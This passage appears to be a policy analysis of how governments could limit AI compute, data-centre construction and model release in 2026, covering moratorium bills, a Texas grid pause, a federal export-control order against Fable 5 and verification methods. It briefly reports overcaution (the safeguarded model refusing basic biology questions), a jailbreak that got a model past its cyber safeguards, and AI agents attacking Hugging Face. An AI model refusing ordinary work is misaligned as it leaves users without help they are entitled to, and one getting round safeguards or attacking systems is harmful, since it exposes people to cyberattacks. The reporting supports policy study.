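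The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a US Senate bill, covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 20 megawatts can power roughly 14,000 chips. At the speeds assumed earlier, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 200 days. The bill therefore covers data centres much smaller than Colossus, which used around 300 megawatts in 2025, but large enough to train a model that California's law would cover.

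No company could apply for an exception. The moratorium would end for everyone once Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it. Under those laws, AI products would need federal approval as safe and effective before release, and workers would have to share in the economic gains. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and affected communities could approve or reject each one.

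The bill's sponsors want to slow AI development to "give democracy a chance to catch up", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The findings mention job losses, surveillance and human extinction, so safety is one of the bill's purposes. But developers could still train on their existing chips without approval under the bill. In the short term, it would limit the growth of American data-centre capacity more than the danger of the next model.

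The bill tries to keep construction from moving abroad by banning exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws. The ban would not stop those countries from making their own chips. It would also hurt American chipmakers, and allies would have to adopt much of Sanders's domestic programme to keep buying from them.

IFP criticises the ban for slowing AI research and denying people new computing resources they could use on other problems. The criticism is fair, because a hospital that wants more capacity for an existing diagnostic model would compete for the same chips as a developer training a new one, and the ban would not favour the hospital.

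When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass either chamber. But Democrats then campaigned on public anger about data centres and won both chambers in November. Two weeks later, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, as reported in Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Two-thirds of Americans oppose building more data centres, according to an ABC News poll cited in American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). Hundreds of municipalities have banned them, and New York is considering the first statewide ban.

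A narrower federal bill, described in TechRadar's *Public lands belong in public hands*, would require Congress to authorise new data centres on certain federal land. Representative Maxine Dexter proposed it because of concerns about water, electricity, wildlife and public access. A developer could avoid the requirement by building on private land.

### Texas stops new connections to the grid

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's electricity regulators to audit data centres seeking to join the grid and to stop connecting new ones until the audit was finished. He cited concerns about energy affordability, grid reliability and water supplies, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90 percent of the requests came from data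 centres.

The order applied to data centres of any size. The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on and suspended its study of how much power to allocate to the first group of large users. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

The permit freeze was difficult to carry out. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners found that some construction permits were still going through. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper. It began issuing permits again in mid-November, after the governor's office told it that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts.

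The grid pause appears to have lasted longer. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December. Abbott has since lost his seat to Gina Hinojosa, who promised during the campaign to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws.

Because data centres need electricity, a government can use its existing powers over the supply to stop a large share of new compute within a day. However, projects that generate all their own power may be exempt from the Texas pause on data-centre interconnections, as may those in about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A long pause would give developers a reason to build gas plants on site.

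The audit also shows that a company's stated plans can be a poor measure of real investment. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, with 302 gigawatts of demand, from its first study and placed 204 projects, with 66 gigawatts, in its top tier. A regulator that counted requests as commitments would have greatly overestimated what companies were going to build. To check which projects are real, it would need the kind of information Texas demanded, including how each project is financed and who controls it.

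### The growth limit in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, the scenario that presents Plan A, limits compute for a different reason, to limit growth. The AI Futures Project wrote it to show how governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox write that nations in the scenario use a cap-and-trade system for compute to hold growth to one doubling a year. They seem to mean growth of the economy, which AI systems would mostly run by then. Proceeds from the system pay for a dividend to citizens, few of whom still have jobs.

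Under cap-and-trade, a government sets a total and issues permits that companies can buy and sell. Suppose it issues permits for 100 units of compute one year and 200 the next, doubling each company's allocation. A company that had 10 units and now wants 30 would receive 20 and have to buy another 10 from other companies. The total stays at 200, but no official asks what the company will do with its chips, so a reckless developer could outbid a careful one.

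One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would reverse Plan A's priorities by heavily restricting the supply of compute and doing less to stop algorithmic progress. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, but that is a personal estimate given without a calculation. Forethought's worry about stored compute also supports restricting the supply.

| Measure | What it limits | Who can approve more | Stated purpose |
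|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | All construction and upgrades of AI data centres | Nobody, until Congress ends the moratorium | Slow AI until laws protect the public |
| Dexter bill | Data centres on certain federal land | Congress | Protect land, water and public access |
| Texas grid pause | New connections to the ERCOT grid | Nobody, until regulators finish the audit | Protect the grid, energy prices and water |
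| *AI 2040* | Growth, through total compute | Companies can buy permits from one another | Keep growth to one doubling a year |

None of these measures would have a regulator decide whether a developer's investment plan is safe. The Sanders bill is closest in its motives, but the safety approval it calls for applies to products, and it would ban construction however careful the developer was. Another commenter on *AI 2040* would ban existing AI companies from seeking more investment, which would limit capital directly on safety grounds but would also give companies no way to apply for permission to raise more.

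### Permission to build a hospital

Hospitals are the best-studied American example of private companies needing permission to invest. New York passed the first certificate-of-need law in 1964. Under such a law, a hospital must convince a state agency that the community needs a project before building, adding beds or buying expensive equipment. Insurers at the time largely reimbursed hospitals for their costs, so a hospital could add unnecessary beds at other people's expense.

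In 1974 Congress pressed the states without certificate-of-need laws to adopt them and to review capital projects above $150,000. In 1981 it raised that threshold to $600,000, with a separate threshold of $400,000 for major equipment. Congress repealed the federal programme in 1986, but about 35 states still had certificate-of-need laws in 2020.

The process varies by state but usually starts with an application that describes the project and its cost. Officials compare the project with a state plan for beds and services. Competing hospitals can often object at a public hearing, and the losing side can appeal.

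Salkever and Bice (1976), in *The Impact of Certificate-of-Need Controls on Hospital Investment*, estimated that the early laws did not reduce total investment, but led hospitals to add fewer beds and spend more on new services and equipment. They suggested that the agencies had concentrated on beds, so hospitals under pressure to expand had invested in other things. In the same year, Fred Hellinger found signs that hospitals had increased investment before the laws took effect, to avoid the new controls.

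Later results are only slightly more encouraging. *Does Removing Certificate-of-Need Regulations Lead to a Surge in Health Care Spending?* (Conover and Sloan, 1998) found that long-established programmes reduced acute-care spending by about 5 percent per person. Total health spending did not fall significantly, and hospital profits were higher. Acute-care spending did not surge when states repealed the laws.

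*Certificate of Need Laws* (Conover and Bailey, 2020) reviewed 90 articles and found mixed results. On average, the laws were associated with higher health spending, higher mortality among the elderly and fewer deaths from heart surgery. The review estimated that the laws' costs somewhat exceeded their benefits, but this estimate was very uncertain. States that adopted or kept these laws may have differed from other states in ways that also affected spending and health, which makes any estimate hard to interpret.

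### How far the hospital evidence applies

The shift from beds to equipment is the most useful warning for AI, because a developer that needed approval only for new data centres could put better chips into its old ones. Replacing every chip with one three times as fast would triple a site's compute without adding a building. The Sanders bill would prevent this by covering upgrades, but a developer could still spend the money on better algorithms or rent compute in a country that already has the chips.

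Developers would also have a strong incentive to build before a limit took effect, as some hospitals apparently did. A long debate in Congress would give them time. Stopping projects already under way, as the Sanders bill would, makes a rush less attractive but punishes companies that invested in good faith. Any limit would favour the companies that already owned the most chips, much as established hospitals benefited from restrictions on their competitors.

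The hospital studies provide little evidence on whether an approval step can prevent catastrophes, because hospital approvals were never meant to do that. Agencies judged whether a town had enough beds by comparing the number with its population. There is no equivalent number for how much frontier compute the world can safely have. Hospitals also serve patients nearby, while a data centre in another country can often do the same work as a local one. And an agency knows what a proposed heart surgery unit is for, but an approver can't tell from a data centre's plans whether the developer will use it to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

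Hospital spending did not surge after states repealed their laws, but this is only mildly reassuring. Hospitals cannot expand much without more patients, whereas AI developers would probably buy as many chips as they could finance. One advantage of limiting construction, rather than how developers divide their compute, is that the effect would not disappear overnight. If a government lifted a construction ban, a $20 billion data centre would still take two or three years to build, though a company that had already bought the land and arranged the power might be faster.

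The same delay could give a regulator time to prepare. A developer might have to notify the regulator when it signed a contract for enough compute to exceed its training ceiling. The regulator would then have a year or more to hire specialists and decide what evidence it wanted. It could require approval for the training run itself, when much more would be known about the model. The developer would be free to build, but because the regulator might refuse the run, it would have good reason to discuss its plans before signing.

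## Limits on release and deployment

An approver can keep a trained model away from most of the people who might misuse it by refusing to allow its release. In June 2026 the US government restricted two groups of finished models within two weeks, through an order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI. Congress had passed no law setting out how officials should decide either case.

### What a release limit can restrict

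A rule can determine how many people may use a model, which kinds of customer may use it, what it will do for them, and whether the developer's own staff may use it.

The number of users is the easiest of these to count. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to use a model for a serious cyberattack. A release to 300 million people would reach about 3,000 such users, and a release to one million would reach ten. Ten may still be too many if one successful attack could shut down a hospital system, so a cap on users works best for harms that grow gradually with use.

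Limits on the type of customer are meant to keep attackers from using a model at all. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding security flaws in software, only to organisations that maintain critical infrastructure. *Fable's Return and Fallout* explains that these organisations could then fix the flaws. Such limits require the developer to know who its customers are, including people who use the model through another company's product.

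Developers can also restrict what a model does for users. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that block some requests about cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a similar system, in which filters called classifiers check an answer while the model writes it. If a filter finds a possible problem in a higher-risk case, a larger model may review the conversation and withhold the answer. OpenAI also looks for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations.

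Those account checks matter because a filter protects less well against someone who keeps trying. If a filter stopped 99 percent of attempts and each attempt were independent, the chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Real attempts are not independent, but a developer that never closed the accounts of persistent attackers would be relying heavily on the filter.

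A commitment limit could combine these restrictions. For example, a developer might be free to offer a model to anyone with its cyber abilities switched off, and to up to 1,000 vetted organisations with them switched on, but need approval to offer those abilities more widely.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed its safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse.

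At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive covered foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

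The directive did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

The Commerce Department based the directive on its power to control exports, which lets it require a licence for sending sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export (a "deemed export"), which is how the directive could apply to Anthropic's staff in America. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known use of export controls to restrict a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

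Export controls were an awkward way to restrict access to an AI service. The department has controlled encryption software for decades, but the Atlantic Council notes that existing controls on AI apply to defined uses, such as developing a weapon. The June directive suspended an entire service for a whole class of people, regardless of how they used it.

This was formally an approval requirement, since foreign nationals could have used the models if the department had granted an export licence. But the department had published no standard that a developer could meet to get one. The restriction ended when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

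Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak (a technique for getting around safeguards) was narrow and unlocked Mythos's cyber abilities in one specific case. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the company also believed the same technique would work on other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view in an open letter. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The government never publicly disclosed a specific threat, so outsiders cannot judge whether the order was justified.

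Anthropic's comparison with other models is a good argument that the government was inconsistent, because attackers could switch to a competitor's model, but a weaker argument that Fable 5 was safe. If five companies release models with the same flaw, each can point to the other four, and a regulator that accepts this argument can never restrict any of them. A consistent regulator might have to restrict all five. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases.

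On 26 June the government let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

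According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*, Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The extra caution also affected ordinary customers, some of whom complained that the model refused basic biology questions. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8 as well.

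The promise to coordinate on future models may matter more than the new classifier. If Anthropic has to wait for the government's answer before releasing its next model, the government has obtained an approval requirement without passing a law. The two sides negotiated in private, so other developers can't use the outcome as guidance.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 before releasing it. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before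 its launch.

OpenAI agreed to stagger the release, and on 26 June it began a limited preview of its flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. The government had approved all of the first customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI described the process as sending names to officials and receiving feedback. OpenAI said that this should not become the "long-term default", but thought cooperation was the best way to reach a wider release soon.

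In OpenAI's own tests, Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" cyber level in its safety policy. The company had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for jailbreaks that would work across many different requests.

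The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the Commerce Department, then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. A White House official disputed this account, saying in Axios' *Scoop* that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

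| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Export-control directive | Request from two White House offices |
| Legal force | Binding | None |
| Timing | Three days after Fable 5's release | Before release |
| Who could not use the models | Foreign nationals under the directive, but everyone in practice | Anyone outside a list that officials reviewed |
| Time until general access | 19 days for Fable 5; Mythos 5 remained restricted | 13 days |
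| Condition for wider access | Security commitments to the Commerce Department | None published |

OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it may not have felt free to, since the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's best models offline two weeks earlier. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls served as an implicit threat to every other developer. Fear may not be the whole explanation, because Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable order. But when OpenAI received the request, it knew that the government had a way to enforce such a request.

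### Executive Order 14409

The government made both interventions while it was still designing a voluntary system. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the order gave agencies 60 days to create a framework for testing models before release.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which officials help to choose. Because this period comes before the release to partners, the public might wait considerably longer than the 30 days that press reports usually described.

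The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence for new models. The White House official who denied giving OpenAI permission cited this provision as a bar on mandatory licensing. But the provision doesn't remove agencies' powers under other laws, and a later section expressly preserves them. The Commerce Department could therefore issue its directive ten days later without contradicting the order's text, although the directive fitted badly with the order's voluntary approach.

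A general licensing system would need a law authorizing it. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that courts would quickly block a permit requirement that had no plausible basis in statute. Export controls arguably let the government rely on an existing statute, but they give it a reason to focus on foreigners even when any user of the model could pose a danger.

On 4 August the White House showed the finished framework to selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Various officials take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.

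The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. This is a serious gap, because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have copies, and users can remove its safeguards. A company could also avoid the review by making its model open, though few would want to give away their most valuable product.

Critics also warned that Washington might be deciding who gets a head start in the AI race, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Companies outside the process can't prepare for a framework they have never seen, while their larger competitors can at least use what they remember of it.

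### The proposals for a permanent system

OpenAI published a plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, in early June. Under it, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan (2026), in a commentary with the same title, argues that the evaluation requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Much of the rest of the plan depends on definitions and tests that don't exist yet. OpenAI would also make developers liable for severe harms, but it states this only as a principle.

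Under Anthropic's June framework, a government agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, used an unqualified or biased evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if an assessment found that the developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

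Anthropic also lists options for restraining the agency, which legislators could combine. They could require the agency to ask a court for each remedy, with faster or provisional action when a catastrophe is imminent. They could also bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk and require it to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike.

Under this framework, the developer would not need permission before each release, and the agency could ban further releases only after a violation. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, appears to want something closer to an approval requirement. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests, and would let the government block or reverse a release that did not meet high safety standards.

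Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require testing but not approval. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, including its weights (the internal values that training produces), at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The NSA would give advice that the developer could ignore. The bill does not specify what happens if the tests take longer than 21 days or the developer disputes the results, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

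The penalty for withholding access looks weak. The minimum fine is $100,000 a day, while a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. A developer would also get notice and seven days to comply before enforcement began, so it could apparently release a model first and hand it over only after the government gave notice.

| Design | What triggers it | Deadline | Who decides | Remedy | Appeal | Status in December 2026 |
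|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified cyber test | Up to 30 days' access before release to partners | NSA director on coverage; developer on release | None in the order | None; the order creates no enforceable rights | Issued in June; the voluntary framework was still secret in October |
| OpenAI's plan | A capability threshold still to be defined | Release may go ahead if CAISI is late | CAISI evaluates; developer decides | Liability for severe harm | No power to block, so no block to appeal | Company proposal |
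| Anthropic's framework | One of four listed violations | Risk reports every six months; no waiting period before release | Agency, possibly through a court | Fines, a ban on further releases, limits on existing models | Fast judicial review, as an option | Company proposal |
| Secure AI Act | Capabilities that pose serious national risks | Access 21 days before release | NSA tests; developer decides | At least $100,000 a day for withholding access | No process for disputed test results | Introduced in July; not law |

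Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in the same week as OpenAI's plan. The draft would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. King & Spalding describes the two representatives' proposals as focused on transparency and safety standards, which is different from deciding whether a particular model may go on sale. The draft also raises Khan's main concern about OpenAI's plan, that if Congress overrides the state laws before federal testing works, developers may face neither for several years.

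The draft was not law in December either. The current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

Leading AI companies have also proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with them. An industry body could probably hire specialists more easily than a government agency, but the companies it regulated might have more influence over it.

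### Discretion and fixed rules

The Fable case shows why a regulator needs some discretion. The jailbreak emerged within days of release, and nobody could have written a rule about that technique in advance. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could not have acted on Amazon's finding alone. If the developer had filed its reports properly, the agency would have needed a risk assessment or an independent evaluation that found a significant catastrophic risk. This requirement protects a developer from a hostile agency but could delay action when the danger is real.

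The same case shows how discretion can look like favouritism. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic then received a binding order in June, while OpenAI received a request. The difference could be innocent, because Fable 5 was already on sale when the flaw appeared and OpenAI had involved officials early. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But without published criteria or a written explanation, the government can't easily show that it would have treated another company the same way.

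The AI Futures Project warns that bias is harder to prove in a risk assessment than in a compute count. That applies here, because a biased official who only has to cite "national security concerns" is unlikely to be caught. However, a compute rule would not have helped with the jailbreak, which did not change how much compute the model had used. Someone still has to judge the danger, so the safeguards have to control how officials make and defend that judgement.

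The Atlantic Council proposes several checks on the government's power to restrict AI models. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence, and the developer could appeal. The government would also publish the criteria for restricting a model, though some technical details could stay secret.

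The written finding and the appeal would probably have made the most difference to Anthropic. The expiry date would not have mattered, since the government lifted its order after 18 days. A hostile official could still take a product off the market for a month, which is a long time when competitors release new models every few weeks. The requirement for ongoing harm also seems too strict for the worst risks, because if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the government should not have to wait for an attack before restricting it.

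Discretion over which customers get early access is also open to abuse. A Cato Institute analyst warned in June that officials could use their role in choosing partners under the executive order against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Center for American Progress gives the example of one political party getting a powerful new model before an election while the other does not. Letting any organisation qualify by meeting published security standards would leave less room for abuse.

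A regulator with no deadline can block a model by delaying its decision indefinitely. But if the developer may release the model when the deadline passes, as in OpenAI's plan, an understaffed regulator ends up approving models it has not examined. Suppose five companies each submit a model every two months and each review takes 30 days. The regulator would have 30 reviews a year and an average of two or three at a time, with more when companies submitted models together. The Atlantic Council describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director.

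The GPT-5.6 preview suggests a compromise. If the regulator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model to vetted organisations while tests continued, and the regulator would have to justify any further delay to a general release in writing. Defenders would get the model early, and a missed deadline would not by itself expose everyone to an untested product.

### Models that stay inside the company

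A limit on release usually doesn't affect a model that only the developer uses. The Secure AI Act applies when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI's plan requires an evaluation before release. A company could use a model for its own research for a year without triggering either requirement. The EU's powers over models on the market have much the same gap.

Because of export law, the order against Anthropic also applied to the company's foreign employees, but it did not stop American staff from using the models.

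The White House framework may go a little further. During the 30-day review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it, and limit employees' access, according to Axios. If the access limits apply to the developer's own researchers, the review would briefly keep the newest model out of AI research, much as Amodei's proposed waiting period would. But officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so the researchers might already have used the model for months.

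Anthropic's framework addresses internal use more directly. Developers' risk reports would have to include any substantially riskier internal models and consider the danger from using models internally. It is less clear whether the agency's remedies would cover internal use, because they concern "deployment", a word Anthropic sometimes uses for internal use as well as release. A law based on the framework should specify whether the agency could stop a company from using its own model. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers internal use, but only once there is an imminent catastrophic risk.

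Strict limits on release could make this gap worse. If a developer could not sell a powerful model it had trained, the most profitable use for its chips might be to run that model on its own research. Outsiders would then have less chance to find the model's flaws. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak because they could use the product. The White House framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even though OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

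A commitment limit could cover internal use by letting a developer run a new model for testing up to a ceiling and requiring approval for more. Setting the ceiling as a share of compute would be difficult because even a small share allows a lot of use. For the hypothetical developer with 10^28 FLOP a year, 1 percent is 10^26 FLOP, which is enough for 10^14 tokens if the model needs 10^12 operations per token. One copy writing 50 tokens a second produces about 1.6 billion tokens in a year, so the 1 percent allowance would be enough to run roughly 63,000 copies all year.

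That is far more than a small test and could amount to a very large automated research staff. Under a ceiling of 100 copies, the copies would use less than 0.002 percent of the developer's compute. A regulator would therefore do better to limit the number of copies or the tasks they may perform, and would need someone inside the company to check.

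## Checking compliance, and how organisations respond to thresholds

A limit on the number of copies, like any other commitment limit, works only if someone can check whether the developer complies, and the developer holds nearly all of the evidence. The developer may also follow the wording of a limit while defeating its purpose, for instance by splitting one large project into several small ones. Public officials have faced similar thresholds for decades when buying goods and services, and economists have measured how those officials respond.

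### What an auditor has to establish

To check a limit on the size of a training run, the auditor needs the total number of operations, which can be estimated in two ways. The first is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. If 20,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 60 days, they perform about 4.1 × 10^25 operations. The second uses a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per token of text for each of the model's parameters (its internal values). A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters trained on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens also takes about 4.1 × 10^25 operations. If the chip logs gave a much higher figure than the second method, the auditor would want to know what else the chips had been used for.

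Neither method finds undeclared chips, which matter most under a limit on shares of compute. The hypothetical developer with 10^28 FLOP a year may use 5 percent, or 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for capabilities research. If it secretly rented another 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of what it had declared, and used it all for that research, it would triple its capabilities compute.

To check compliance with a limit on which models may help with AI research, an auditor has to see what each model did and for whom, and asking staff is a poor substitute. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees later estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto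 freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Developers keep account records, which can help an auditor check a limit on users. But a single business account may serve thousands of people through another company's product, so the auditor would also need that company's figures.

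| Limit | What the auditor must establish | Most useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a run | All operations used to train the model | Chip logs, compared with the model's size and training data | Undeclared chips |
| Share of compute | Total compute and the purpose of each part | Chip inventory, cloud bills, customer payments | Mislabelled work |
| Use of a model in research | Which model did which task | Activity logs, read by someone inside the company | Disputes over what counts as AI research |
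| Number of users | Who can reach the model | Account records and spot checks of identity | Access through other companies' products |

### Evidence that is available now

IFP thinks the government may be able to enforce domestic limits today, without any new technology, through the threat of legal action. A company that falsified its records would have to trust everyone who knew the truth to keep quiet. The AI Futures Project suggests that whistleblower protections and interviews might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute if the penalties for cheating were harsh, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access.

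Whistleblowing works better when many people know about a violation. If 200 employees knew about a concealed training run and each had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, there would be a 98 percent chance of at least one report. If only 20 knew, the chance would be 33 percent. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may know what a company is training, so whistleblowing could become less reliable just as the limits become more important. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who reasonably believe their company is breaking the law or creating a catastrophic danger.

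Cloud providers bill for chip time, so an auditor can check a developer's reported compute use against records the developer did not write. These records are less useful if the provider owns part of the developer, and no help if the developer runs its own data centres.

A data centre's electricity use gives a rough upper limit on how much computation it could have done. At 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 chip, including cooling, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 97 gigawatt-hours. A site that used 30 gigawatt-hours in a year would have struggled to complete that run with H100s. But chips three times as efficient would need only about 32 gigawatt-hours, so the auditor has to know which chips the site uses. An electricity bill also doesn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

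In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Lawyers in such a case can generally demand internal documents that a company would never volunteer. But a lawsuit usually starts after something has gone wrong, so courts can punish a breach of a ceiling more easily than they can prevent one.

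### Methods that are still research

IFP describes four technologies that could check how a company or country uses its chips with less intrusion:

- Meters attached to a data centre would record a few signals, such as power draw, and infer what type of work the chips were doing.
- Secure components inside chips would support claims about how the owner had used them. Nvidia's existing Confidential Computing technology is an early version.
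- Spot checks would re-run a small sample of the data centre's work to confirm that it matched what the owner had declared.
- A trusted AI system would inspect confidential records, report only whether the owner had broken the rules, and then have its memory wiped.

None of these is mature. IFP says barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification, even by some optimistic measures.

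Spot checks show both the promise and the difficulty. If a forbidden training run consisted of 300 separate jobs and the auditor re-ran a random 1 percent of all jobs, the chance of checking at least one of them would be

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

A developer that packed the same run into ten large jobs would reduce that chance to about 10 percent. The auditor could respond by sampling chip time instead of jobs, which would make large jobs more likely to be selected. It would be harder to meet the other requirement, that the method not expose the developer's code and data.

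Cryptography may help with this. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a statement is true, such as that a run stayed below a ceiling, without revealing anything else about the run. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can confirm which software it is running. The AI Futures Project thinks a company would have to tamper with the hardware in its own data centres to break software-only methods like these, and considers this unlikely. It therefore expects embedded auditors to be enough for domestic rules, with these tools as a useful addition.

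A government could tamper with hardware much more easily, so an agreement between the United States and China would need stronger checks. IFP thinks such an agreement would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres today. Even a perfect meter would not help with undeclared data centres, which intelligence agencies would have to find.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

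The developers have begun to admit outsiders, though mostly to study how their models behave. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. Accenture would therefore fail a test proposed by a group of evaluators, who argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

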